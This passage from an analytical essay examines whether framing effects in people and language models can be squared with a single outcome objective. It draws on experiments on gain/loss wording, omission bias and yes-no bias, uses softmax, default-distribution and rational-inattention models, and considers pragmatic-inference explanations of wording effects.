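| Who votes | Every living human | Not specified |
| You choose A and most people choose A | You survive | Not specified |
| You choose A and most people choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B and most people choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B and most people choose B | Not specified | You survive |

Both versions leave out information, which Wang and Zhang fill in the natural way to make the versions equivalent. Read literally, the version that describes few votes for B gives no reason to choose B, and the other doesn't say that A is safe. The second version also puts the words "everyone will survive" next to a majority for B, although everyone would also survive a unanimous vote for A. The difference of 64.5 points therefore reflects missing information as well as wording, so it isn't a clean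 measure of a framing effect. It still shows that a small rewrite can greatly change a model's choices. The three Mistral models went from choosing B in none of their 60 trials to choosing it in all 60.

Research on omission bias raises a similar problem. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when doing nothing leads to opposite results in two versions of a case. Lee, Song and colleagues wrote 218 pairs of scenarios to measure it in *OMIT the Action* (2026). In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured. In the first version, the driver's friend is waiting to be told to put it down, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to put it down unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both questions means that the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly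 in the second.

Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. The larger model had the lower rate in each of three families; among Llama 3.1 models, for example, the rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but was still inconsistent, because it answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of pairs, which also produces opposite results. The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues selected the scenarios. They kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to follow five different moral philosophies. The average rate of answering "no" to both versions was 30% on these scenarios, compared with about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones.

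One of the paired questions is about ordering a killing, and the other is about failing to prevent one. Someone who cares about what they do, as well as about the deer, can answer "no" to both without contradiction. The study rules out an objective that depends only on what happens to the deer, but a broader outcome objective could still fit the answers.

### Approving and opposing

A model with a settled moral view should give opposite answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this in 1.35 million trials with 20 dilemmas and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Neither Huang nor the three teams that studied gains and losses tested the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so their figures describe earlier models.

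An answer of "yes" combines a verdict, a particular word and a position in the list of printed options. If a model's answers to the two questions clash, any of these could be the cause. Huang separated word from position by printing "yes" first in some prompts and "no" first in others. Let d be the bias on a scale from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes". If d₁ is the bias with "yes" printed first and d₂ the bias with "no" printed first, then

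word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2,

and the two effects add up to d₁. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91, made up of −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. It leaned towards "no" and towards whichever option came last.

A model can answer "no" to both questions without contradicting itself, because it might neither approve of something nor oppose it. To check for this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, while still varying the question and the order. A model that really held the neutral view would still reject both statements. Sonnet 4.5 did not tend to do so, which means it had been favoring the word "no".

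Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had a bias of only −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no test, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on the same scale, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The yes-or-no test can miss this preference because "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so a pull away from the word can cancel a pull towards the verdict. Huang found the same preference with four other sets of labels.

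Every combination of model and reasoning setting showed at least one of these biases. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model gave the two courses of action nearly equal numerical ratings. When it rated one course clearly higher, it usually gave matching answers to both questions.

Reasoning reduced bias unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the reasoning setting rose, while its score on the ordinary test barely changed. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99% of calls.

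### When the average hides the changes

Rewording factual questions can show whether wording affects what a model can retrieve or work out. Because these questions have right answers, a changed answer is not evidence about what the model values. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from two factual and two mathematical tests. They discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks for equivalence and switched off random sampling, so that a model given the same text would give the same answer.

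Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 points. On one mathematics test, GPT-4o solved 79.2% of the problems in their original wording, and its most common answer across the different wordings was also right on 79.2%. That answer differed from its original one on 9.7% of the problems, but accuracy stayed the same because as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In the worst cases, the most common answer differed from the original on 23% of questions, and different wordings produced conflicting answers on 47%.

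Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, but still not fully consistent. The study tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the Qwen 3 family.

Some paraphrases change little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, built a test called ProtectionBench, in which a person or animal at little risk competes for attention with an object that is about to be damaged. In one case, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to decide which to move under cover first. Li and colleagues had another model reword the prompts, and kept 262 rewordings that two further models judged equivalent. This is how often four of the tested models put the person or animal first:

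| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% |

For the first three models, the change is within the margin of error. The figures are also averages, so opposite changes on individual prompts could cancel out, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' accuracy figures. The paraphrases kept the two actions in their original order and did not introduce a contrast between gains and losses, so they left out two of the changes that had the largest effects elsewhere.

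Despite the small shifts, models do respond to the text in this test. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues inserted one sentence into the written reasoning of four models, stating that protecting a living creature should come before protecting property. The sentence raised the share of choices that put the person or animal first by 19 to 38 points, compared with a neutral sentence of the same length. Unlike a paraphrase, which is meant to add nothing, this sentence adds a moral rule.

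### Attempts to remove the effect

Ge and colleagues' comparison of existing models suggests that training in mathematics makes choices between gambles more stable, but they did not train a model to ignore wording. Most direct attempts to make models ignore wording involve changing the prompt.

The simplest fix was also the most successful. Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every advice prompt, using the same format. Changes of answer fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, which is about how often identical prompts had produced different answers. But this makes the two prompts almost the same, so it doesn't make the models less sensitive to wording. When Zhang and colleagues instead left the prompts as they were and told the model to identify both probabilities and base its answer on them, the rate fell only to 22.8%.

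Lee and colleagues tested four prompts meant to reduce omission bias. On average, models answered "no" to both versions less often if they reasoned step by step or stated a general moral principle before answering. The other two prompts made the bias worse. One had the model give a tentative answer and then argue for the opposite, and the other had it imagine the same case with the default reversed. They suggest that a model that has already committed to inaction goes on to justify it. Both of the helpful prompts also produced more "yes" answers to both versions, so part of the improvement replaced one inconsistency with another.

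Faghih and colleagues had each model write paraphrases of a factual question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The test measured accuracy on a single wording, so it doesn't show whether the models became more consistent.

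Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed and changed the form of the answer. The models described in their own words what they would do, and a separate model recorded which course of action they had chosen. The models committed to one course in 97.5% of cases, and two different recording models always recorded the same one. These decisions also correlated well with the numerical ratings the same models gave each course (the median correlation was 0.87). Much of the disagreement between "approve" and "oppose" therefore came from the form of the answer, and the models had fairly stable leanings on these 20 dilemmas. The result doesn't show whether the models would keep those leanings if the dilemmas themselves were described differently.

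## Can random error around one objective explain the changes?

People make mistakes and sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions. An observer who believes in an outcome objective can therefore attribute reversals to error. A shopper who values the beef more than the chicken might still sometimes choose the chicken. To test this defence, the observer must specify how the errors arise and how the wording could affect them.

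### From one objective to choice probabilities

Let P(a) be the probability that the agent chooses option a, and u(a) the value of its outcome. An agent who only maximises expected utility puts all the probability on the best option. Adding an *entropy term* to the objective makes the best policy random. Entropy,

H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a),

is zero when one option is certain and largest when all the options are equally likely. The agent now picks the probabilities that maximise

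Σ P(a)u(a) + T·H(P),

where the *temperature* T is the weight of the entropy term. The probabilities have to add up to 1. With μ as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

u(a) − T ln P(a) − T − μ = 0.

T and μ are the same for every option, so P(a) is proportional to exp(u(a)/T). Dividing by the total gives the *softmax* rule, which economists call the multinomial logit:

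P(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Σ exp(u(b)/T).

Because entropy is strictly concave, there is no other maximum. For two options x and y, the rule simplifies to

ln [P(x)/P(y)] = (u(x) − u(y))/T.

If x is worth one unit more than y, the agent chooses x 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% of the time at 1 and 62% of the time at 2.

The same probabilities can come from a *random utility model*, in which the agent adds a fresh random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If each error is T times an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the agent chooses x over y with exactly the softmax probability. This is because the difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution.

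Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply this equivalence to language models. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. The scores take the place of utilities, but the model computes them from the whole prompt, and the equivalence doesn't require two descriptions of the same options to produce the same scores. So the softmax step is not evidence that the model has an outcome objective.

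Rewording a problem doesn't change its outcomes. If an agent has one fixed objective u and a fixed temperature T, every term in the softmax formula stays the same, so the agent must choose each option with the same probability under both wordings. The same is true for any other distribution of errors, as long as the wording doesn't affect it.

Such an agent can still be inconsistent. Someone who takes the sure option 70% of the time under either wording, with independent errors, will take the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3). They will do the reverse in another 21%, so the switches cancel out. The switches did not cancel out in the disease problem, where the gap between 72% and 22% would be almost nine standard errors if both groups had shared one underlying probability. They also did not cancel out when Birnbaum showed the same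 people gambles in merged and split form.

### If the wording changes the amount of error

Some descriptions may be harder to think about than others. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) treats the inverse of temperature as the resources an agent has for deliberation, so a confusing description might raise the temperature just as a shortage of time would.

For a single agent with two options, changing the temperature helps very little. Since T is positive, (u(x) − u(y))/T has the same sign at every temperature. An agent who prefers x therefore chooses it nearly always at low temperatures and barely more than half the time at high ones, but never less than half the time.

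A group's choices can change in more ways than one person's, because its members may prefer different options and the wording may affect their temperatures differently. Let s be the share of people who prefer x.

1. The pooled probability of x is lowest when those who prefer x choose it only half the time and the others never choose it. It is then s/2.
2. It is highest when those who prefer x always choose it and the others choose it half the time. It is then s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2.
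3. The difference between (1 + s)/2 and s/2 is one half, whatever s is.

Indifferent people choose x half the time, which is within the same limits. Random assignment gives both groups about the same s, so temperature alone cannot produce a gap of more than 50 points between them.

The original disease experiment sits exactly at this limit. Under loss wording, 22% chose the sure option, so s can be at most 0.44. Under gain wording, 72% chose it, so s must be at least 0.44. Random error could therefore explain the results only if exactly 44% of people prefer the sure option. They would have to choose it every time under gain wording and toss a coin under loss wording. The other 56%, who prefer the gamble, would have to toss a coin under gain wording and choose the gamble every time under loss wording.

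The more natural story, that one wording is more confusing for everybody, cannot produce the result either. Suppose the gain wording is the confusing one. The 72% there is 22 points above one half, and only people who prefer the sure option can raise the average above one half. Under the loss wording, with less confusion, they would raise it by at least as much. To bring the average down to 22%, the people who prefer the gamble would then have to lower it by at least 50 points (28 + 22). Each person can shift from one half by at most 50 points, so everyone would have to prefer the gamble, leaving nobody who prefers the sure option to produce the 72%. The same argument applies if the loss wording is the confusing one.

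The 50-point limit doesn't rule out temperature as the explanation for the smaller gaps, of about 30 points, in later replications. Birnbaum's gambles are harder to explain this way. Anyone who likes money should prefer the dominant gamble, so even total confusion could push choices of the dominated one no higher than 50%, yet people chose it more often than that in the merged form. Even if some people perversely prefer the dominated gamble, temperature can't explain his test with coloured marbles, where splitting the branches cut the rate by about 60 points, which is over the limit.

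Language models can exceed the limit too. When Chandramouli and Gernand gave models the four risk scenarios without information cards, the gaps between gain and loss wording were 60 points for GPT-4o-mini, 62 for GPT-4.1, 69 for Qwen3 235B and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. These are averages over topics, so s now stands for the share of topics on which a model prefers the safe option, and the same 50-point limit applies. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini extends slightly below 50, but the other three are entirely above it. GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time under gain wording. If random error around one objective explained its choices, it would have to prefer that option on all four topics and choose it at least 50% of the time under loss wording, but it did so only 38% of the time. The gaps for GPT-4o (41 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (27 points) are small enough for temperature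 to explain.

On a single topic, the reserve fund, GPT-4o-mini in runs with cards chose the safe option 90 times out of 90 when the text described money preserved, and 19 times out of 90 when it described money lost. The probability of the safe choice moved from above one half to below it, which a change in temperature alone cannot cause. Chandramouli and Gernand also set the models' sampling temperature to 1 in every run.

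### If the wording changes the default

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. An option's position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. But the models' rankings were fairly stable, and the instability affected their choices only when two options were nearly equal. Changing the temperature would not reverse even a close choice, but adding a small bonus to one option would.

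A *reference distribution* adds such a bonus. It gives each option a default probability q(a), and the agent pays a cost for departing from the defaults. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), the agent maximises expected utility minus a cost proportional to the relative entropy (also called KL divergence) between its choice probabilities and the defaults:

Σ P(a)u(a) − T Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/q(a)].

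The same Lagrange calculation as before, which *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) also uses, shows that P(a) is proportional to q(a) exp(u(a)/T). At very high temperatures the agent follows its defaults, and at very low ones it picks the best option. If the defaults are all equal, the formula reduces to the softmax rule, as *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) notes. For two options,

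ln [P(x)/P(y)] = ln [q(x)/q(y)] + (u(x) − u(y))/T.

An observer can now keep u and T fixed and let the wording change q. In the disease problem, the odds of choosing the sure option were 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 under gain wording and 0.22/0.78 = 0.28 under loss wording, so the default odds must change by a factor of about 9. The factor is about 3 for the typical replication, where 64% chose the sure option under gain wording and 36% under loss wording. It is about 100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which went from 84% to 5%.

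The defaults themselves depend on what the observer assumes about u. Each row of this table reproduces the 72% and the 22% exactly:

| Assumed value of the sure option minus value of the gamble | Default for the sure option, gain wording | Default for the sure option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| +T (sure option better) | 49% | 9% |
| 0 (equally good) | 72% | 22% |
| −T (gamble better) | 87% | 43% |

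This freedom is completely general. Take any data in which the agent chooses every option with some positive probability, and write P_f(a) for the probability of a in frame f. Now pick any utility function u and any temperature T, and define the defaults in each frame as

q_f(a) = P_f(a) exp(−u(a)/T) / Σ P_f(b) exp(−u(b)/T).

These are positive and add up to 1, so they are valid defaults. Multiplying q_f(a) by exp(u(a)/T) cancels the exponential and leaves something proportional to P_f(a), so the model fits the data perfectly in every frame. Since u was arbitrary, the choices provide no evidence about it. An observer could use the utility function of someone who wants as many people as possible to die and get the same perfect fit. Because u is the same in every frame, only the change in q explains the framing effect.

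The problem disappears if the observer knows q from another source, because u(a) then equals T ln [P(a)/q(a)] plus a constant. Researchers can use this formula to recover rewards from a language model whose developers trained it from a known earlier version with a relative-entropy penalty. But nobody has an independent record of people's defaults.

Another approach is to restrict what q can depend on. Breitmoser (2017), in *Discrete Choice with Presentation Effects*, makes choice probabilities proportional to exp(λu + κφ), where φ measures how much the presentation draws attention to an option and λ and κ are weights. The term κφ plays the same role as ln q. Breitmoser applied the model to dictator games, in which one player decides how many tokens to give to another. An equal split meant giving 20 tokens in one experiment and 33 or 34 in another. People like round numbers, so the pattern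 of giving differed between the two. An experimenter can change the number of tokens without changing the total amount of money, or change the payoffs without changing which numbers are round. The effects of u and φ can therefore be separated, provided that u depends only on payoffs and φ only on the presentation. When Breitmoser used the estimates to predict choices in other experiments, the model captured about 80% of the variance, compared with about 40% for standard models.

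*The Focal Luce Model* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) also restricts the effect of presentation enough to recover utilities from choice frequencies. So a reference distribution can be a serious scientific model, but only when the observer limits in advance how it may vary.

In the disease problem, the natural restriction is that gain wording multiplies the odds of choosing the sure option by the same factor whatever is at stake. An observer could then compare problems and learn, for example, that someone likes the sure option more when lives are at risk than when money is. The observer still couldn't tell whether a general tendency to choose sure options belongs to u or to q, because adding a constant to one and subtracting it from the other changes no prediction. To settle that, the observer needs at least one comparison where the true preference is known, or a wording that everyone accepts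 as neutral.

### Where a default might come from

Economists have used the softmax rule for decades without a clear reason why errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay instead derive a version of the rule by assuming that studying the options lowers the agent's payoff. The agent starts with some beliefs about each option's value but doesn't know it. Before choosing, it can study the options in any way it likes, but it loses λ from its payoff for each unit by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty. The total loss is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions it would need to ask.

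The best strategy is to choose option a with a probability proportional to q(a) exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the option's actual payoff and λ, the cost of information, takes the place of the temperature. The default q(a) is the probability of choosing a before any study, averaged over everything the agent thinks might be true. If the options look alike beforehand, their defaults are equal and the rule reduces to ordinary softmax. An option that looks good beforehand has a higher default, and the agent relies more on the defaults when λ is higher.

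This gives framing a plausible mechanism. The word "saved" might make the sure option look attractive at first, and a busy reader might not study the numbers long enough to correct that impression. *Listing Specs* models how the order or emphasis of an option's attributes affects choice, and describes how to include such effects in the same framework.

In Matějka and McKay's model the defaults have to follow from the agent's beliefs, so q is no longer arbitrary. But the observer doesn't see those beliefs either, and with different beliefs the same choices can fit opposite rankings of the options. Suppose readers of the disease problem know that one programme is better by exactly λ, but not which one. If the sure option is better, the model predicts that 72% choose it under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording when readers start out 49% and 31% confident, respectively, that it is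 better. If the gamble is better, the model predicts the same percentages when those starting confidences in the sure option are 67% and 47%.

Matějka and McKay show how to recover both the defaults and the payoffs from choices, if the agent sometimes chooses each of at least three options and its beliefs stay the same while the payoffs vary. A framing effect that works through beliefs breaks the second condition, since each wording then has its own defaults. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) find in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* that an observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can learn very little from its choices without exclusion restrictions. These are assumptions that some observed factor affects one part of the model but not another. With enough of them, the observer can recover the systematic part of the payoffs even if the agent's beliefs are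 wrong.

Rational inattention can also produce changes that random error around fixed values can't. In any random utility model, adding an option can't make an existing one more popular, but under rational inattention it can. Matějka and McKay give an example with one option that pays 0 in the first state of the world and 1 in the second, and another that always pays ½. If the first state is likely enough, the agent takes the safe ½ without investigating which state holds. Now add a third option that brings a large gain in the first state and a large loss in the second. It becomes worth finding out which state holds, and an agent who learns that it is the second will sometimes choose the first option, which it used to ignore.

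### Several orderings instead of one

So far we have assumed that the agent has a single ranking of the options, plus some noise or bias. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether any single ranking with independent noise could account for language models' choices. They gave seven openly available models every pair of items from four lists of 50, asking which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

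Their test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition, because the gap in value between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

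Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this condition over all triples of items. They then simulated choices from a model in which one item's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their average win rates, and never falls as that difference grows. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, favoured sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

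Differences between prompts could produce such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of four prompt wordings and each order of the two items. The excess shortfall remained significant in every condition for every model and task. Its median size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The result also depends on the errors being independent, because errors that are correlated across items can violate the condition too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish such errors from their own explanation.

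They propose that a model contains several rankings and draws one of them each time it chooses. Rankings that are each consistent can combine into a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and tested it on held-out pairs of items. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

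Different rankings can reflect confusion about a fact rather than different values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main one. The mixture also doesn't explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B failed the transitivity test on the car dilemmas, but the fitted mixture gave it a single ranking there, and a single ranking with this kind of noise can't violate the condition.

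A cycle involves choices between different pairs of items, while a framing effect involves the same pair under two descriptions, so an agent can have either problem without the other. For example, the models in Buchanan and Foster's study ranked investments with almost perfect transitivity, even though an option's position affected its value. Like a single ranking, a mixture of rankings with fixed weights gives the same choice probabilities under every equivalent description. It could produce a framing effect only if the wording changed how often the model drew each ranking, but Chawla and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the answers from all four prompt wordings.

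## Are the two descriptions really describing the same option?

The argument against outcome objectives works only if "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same option. But the shopper may learn something from one label that she wouldn't learn from the other, or may not realise that the labels are equivalent. She may also care about a difference between the two purchases that the experimenter ignored. In any of these cases, she could be pursuing one fixed objective even though her choices change with the label.

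### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A shopper who reads "75% lean" learns how much fat is in the beef. She also learns that the seller chose to mention the lean part. If sellers tend to do that when the beef is better, the wording is evidence of quality, and she should take it into account.

In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie (2008) distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each is true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Sher and McKenzie argue that only information equivalence obliges a rational person to choose the same way under both descriptions.

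To find out whether speakers leave such clues, the experimenters had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the result. Each die had either one black side and five white ones or the reverse, and some were secretly weighted towards the rarer colour. Among people who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

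A listener can work backwards from this habit. Suppose she hears only the report, thinks both kinds of dice equally likely, and assumes that speakers who don't mention black mention white. By Bayes' rule,

P(one black side | "three blacks") = 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70

P(one black side | "three whites") = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) = 0.21.

The two reports are logically equivalent, since there were six rolls, but they should leave her with very different beliefs about the die.

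Speakers do the same with a glass of water. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started out full. Listeners made the matching inference about how full the glass had been, and their inference was stronger from "half empty" than from "half full". People usually describe a glass by how full it is, so the less common wording is a better clue to its earlier state.

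Sher and McKenzie also tested listeners without asking them anything about language. They gave each person a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After the pouring, both cups held the same amount. People were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Their answers afterwards showed that they hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

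None of this proves that the inferences cause framing effects. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do, using 414 students and a fictional basketball player described as having a "quite unusual" record. Students who read that he "made 40% of his shots" rated his value to a team at 4.93 out of 10, while those who read that he "missed 60%" rated it at 3.42. A second group read one of these wordings and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Their average estimate was 42% of shots made after reading "made" and 49% after "missed", so the player looked better by comparison under the first wording.

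Each student in a third group then received one of those estimates and the player's full record (40% made and 60% missed). They rated him at 5.50 if the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inferences alone reproduced roughly two-thirds of the original gap, though both gaps have wide margins of error.

If people use the wording to guess what is typical, those who already know what is typical should be less affected by it. Self-rated knowledge of basketball made no significant difference in this experiment. In a second experiment, designed to test this prediction, the wording about the player had a much smaller effect on people who knew more about basketball, but they were as sensitive as everyone else to the wording of a medical treatment's results.

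Skill at picking up implied meaning also seems to strengthen some framing effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which affirms equality but treats boys as the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at detecting such hints were more likely to conclude that the group named second had more natural ability, which would be odd if the effect came from careless reading.

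### How one objective can follow the label

Here is how an outcome objective could produce the shopper's reversal. Suppose she doesn't know how fatty ground beef usually is, and takes a packet that is leaner than most as a sign of good quality. Such a packet is worth 6 to her, a packet that is fattier than most is worth 4, and the chicken is worth 5. She thinks the packet is leaner than most with probability 0.7 if the seller says "75% lean", and with probability 0.3 if the seller says "25% fat". The beef is then worth

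0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 under the lean label

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6 under the fat label.

She buys the beef in the first case and the chicken in the second, although her values never change.

Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud put this idea into Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The two labels express the same proposition, which has one value. But "the beef is 75% lean, and the seller chose to say so" is a different proposition from "the beef is 25% fat, and the seller chose to say so". The seller's choice of label is evidence about other things the shopper doesn't know. Extensionality still holds if the observer counts that choice as part of what the shopper has learned.

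If this defence is right, the shopper's choices should stop depending on the label once she learns that a coin toss decided it, because the words would no longer be evidence of anything. Experimenters do assign wordings at random, but participants have no particular reason to treat the wording they read as random.

The disease problem is a harder case, because both programmes come in the same wording. Even if "saved" hints at something good, it isn't obvious why that would favour the sure option over the gamble. Sher and McKenzie found one suggestive pattern when they gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups described the gamble in much the same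 way, and they could word each programme separately, which the classic experiment doesn't allow. In their 2025 review, McKenzie and colleagues still say that the relevance of such hints to risky choices is not well established.

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The disease problem may be ambiguous in a simpler way. Someone who says they have $20 in their wallet hasn't lied if they have $25. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure option saves at least as many people as the gamble's average of 200. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure option saves at most 200. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible could then prefer the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

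Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, gave participants a choice problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had read the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% said they had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who read it as "at least" showed a framing effect. When Mandel spelled out both parts of the outcome, the share of "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

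These results are less decisive than they look. People who report their interpretation after choosing may pick the one that makes sense of their choice. Those who reported the "exactly" reading were also a minority, so an effect among them would have been harder to detect.

A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the problem. When Mandel did so, the gap between the wordings fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each condition, the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running the "exactly" version in his classes for years. In his two most recent classes, with 250 students in total, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people for certain, and 25% chose to let exactly 400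 die.

DeKay's large replication found a framing effect even with complete descriptions, which supports the same conclusion. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* concludes that an ambiguity affecting the two wordings differently may be enough to produce a framing effect, but doesn't seem to be necessary. McKenzie and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to rational explanations, also find the "at least" reading implausible for gambles over money. Hardly anyone would take a sure gain of $100 to mean $100 or more.

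Neither hints nor ambiguous numbers can explain Birnbaum's event-splitting results. His merged and split forms use the same kinds of words and state every prize and probability. Even if someone read a hint into listing a $12 prize twice, no hint about the background could make the dominated gamble the better choice. So people who choose it in the merged form aren't responding to useful information that the split form lacks.

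### Not knowing that Cicero is Tully

A history student admires the speeches of Cicero but is unimpressed by those of Tully, unaware that both names refer to the same Roman. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, uses this case to show that the usual principle is too strict for people who don't know everything. The student isn't inconsistent, because he thinks Cicero and Tully were two different orators.

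Ignorance isn't always an excuse, though. Fisher also imagines a customer who tries on several dresses. The last is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. Suppose she would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant asked about "the Givenchy one" than if the assistant asked about "the yellow one". Like the student, she doesn't know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. But she has just worn the dress, and she learns nothing more about its fit from the brand. Fisher attributes the difference to snobbery.

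Fisher refines the principle of description invariance to separate these cases. People must evaluate an object in the same way under two descriptions unless

1. they don't know that the descriptions, as they understand them at the time, refer to the same object,
2. they think the descriptions might refer to objects with different properties, and
3. those differences, if real, would justify different evaluations.

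The student meets all three conditions, and the customer fails the last. Someone who reads "200 saved" as "at least 200" also meets them.

Fisher adds a parallel exception for context. A recruiter may know that making 40% of shots and missing 60% are the same performance, and still infer from the wording that typical players do worse or better. She is entitled to use that inference if she doesn't know how typical players perform and the comparison matters to her decision. Fisher includes this exception so that the principle works whether or not a player's standing among other players counts as part of his performance.

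Fisher's phrase "as they understand them at the time" marks a disagreement with Tversky and Kahneman, who would ask whether people regard two problems as equivalent after considering them together. She replies that seeing both versions may change how people read them. "200 people will be saved" might suggest a minimum when read alone, but an exact number when read next to "400 people will die". Fisher acknowledges that this is speculative and needs testing.

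Ignorance also can't explain why some people see the equivalence and stand by their answers. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, some participants switched their answers between the two versions of the disease problem. Only 69% of these switchers in one experiment, and 47% in another, said afterwards that they should treat the versions the same. McKenzie and colleagues recently gave people both versions of a similar problem, and about 20% switched. The researchers then showed the versions side by side and explained that they differed only in wording. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), the switchers rated answering them differently at 1.3 on average. Arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed people's views. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, but they conflict with Kahneman and Tversky's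 impression that people want to be consistent.

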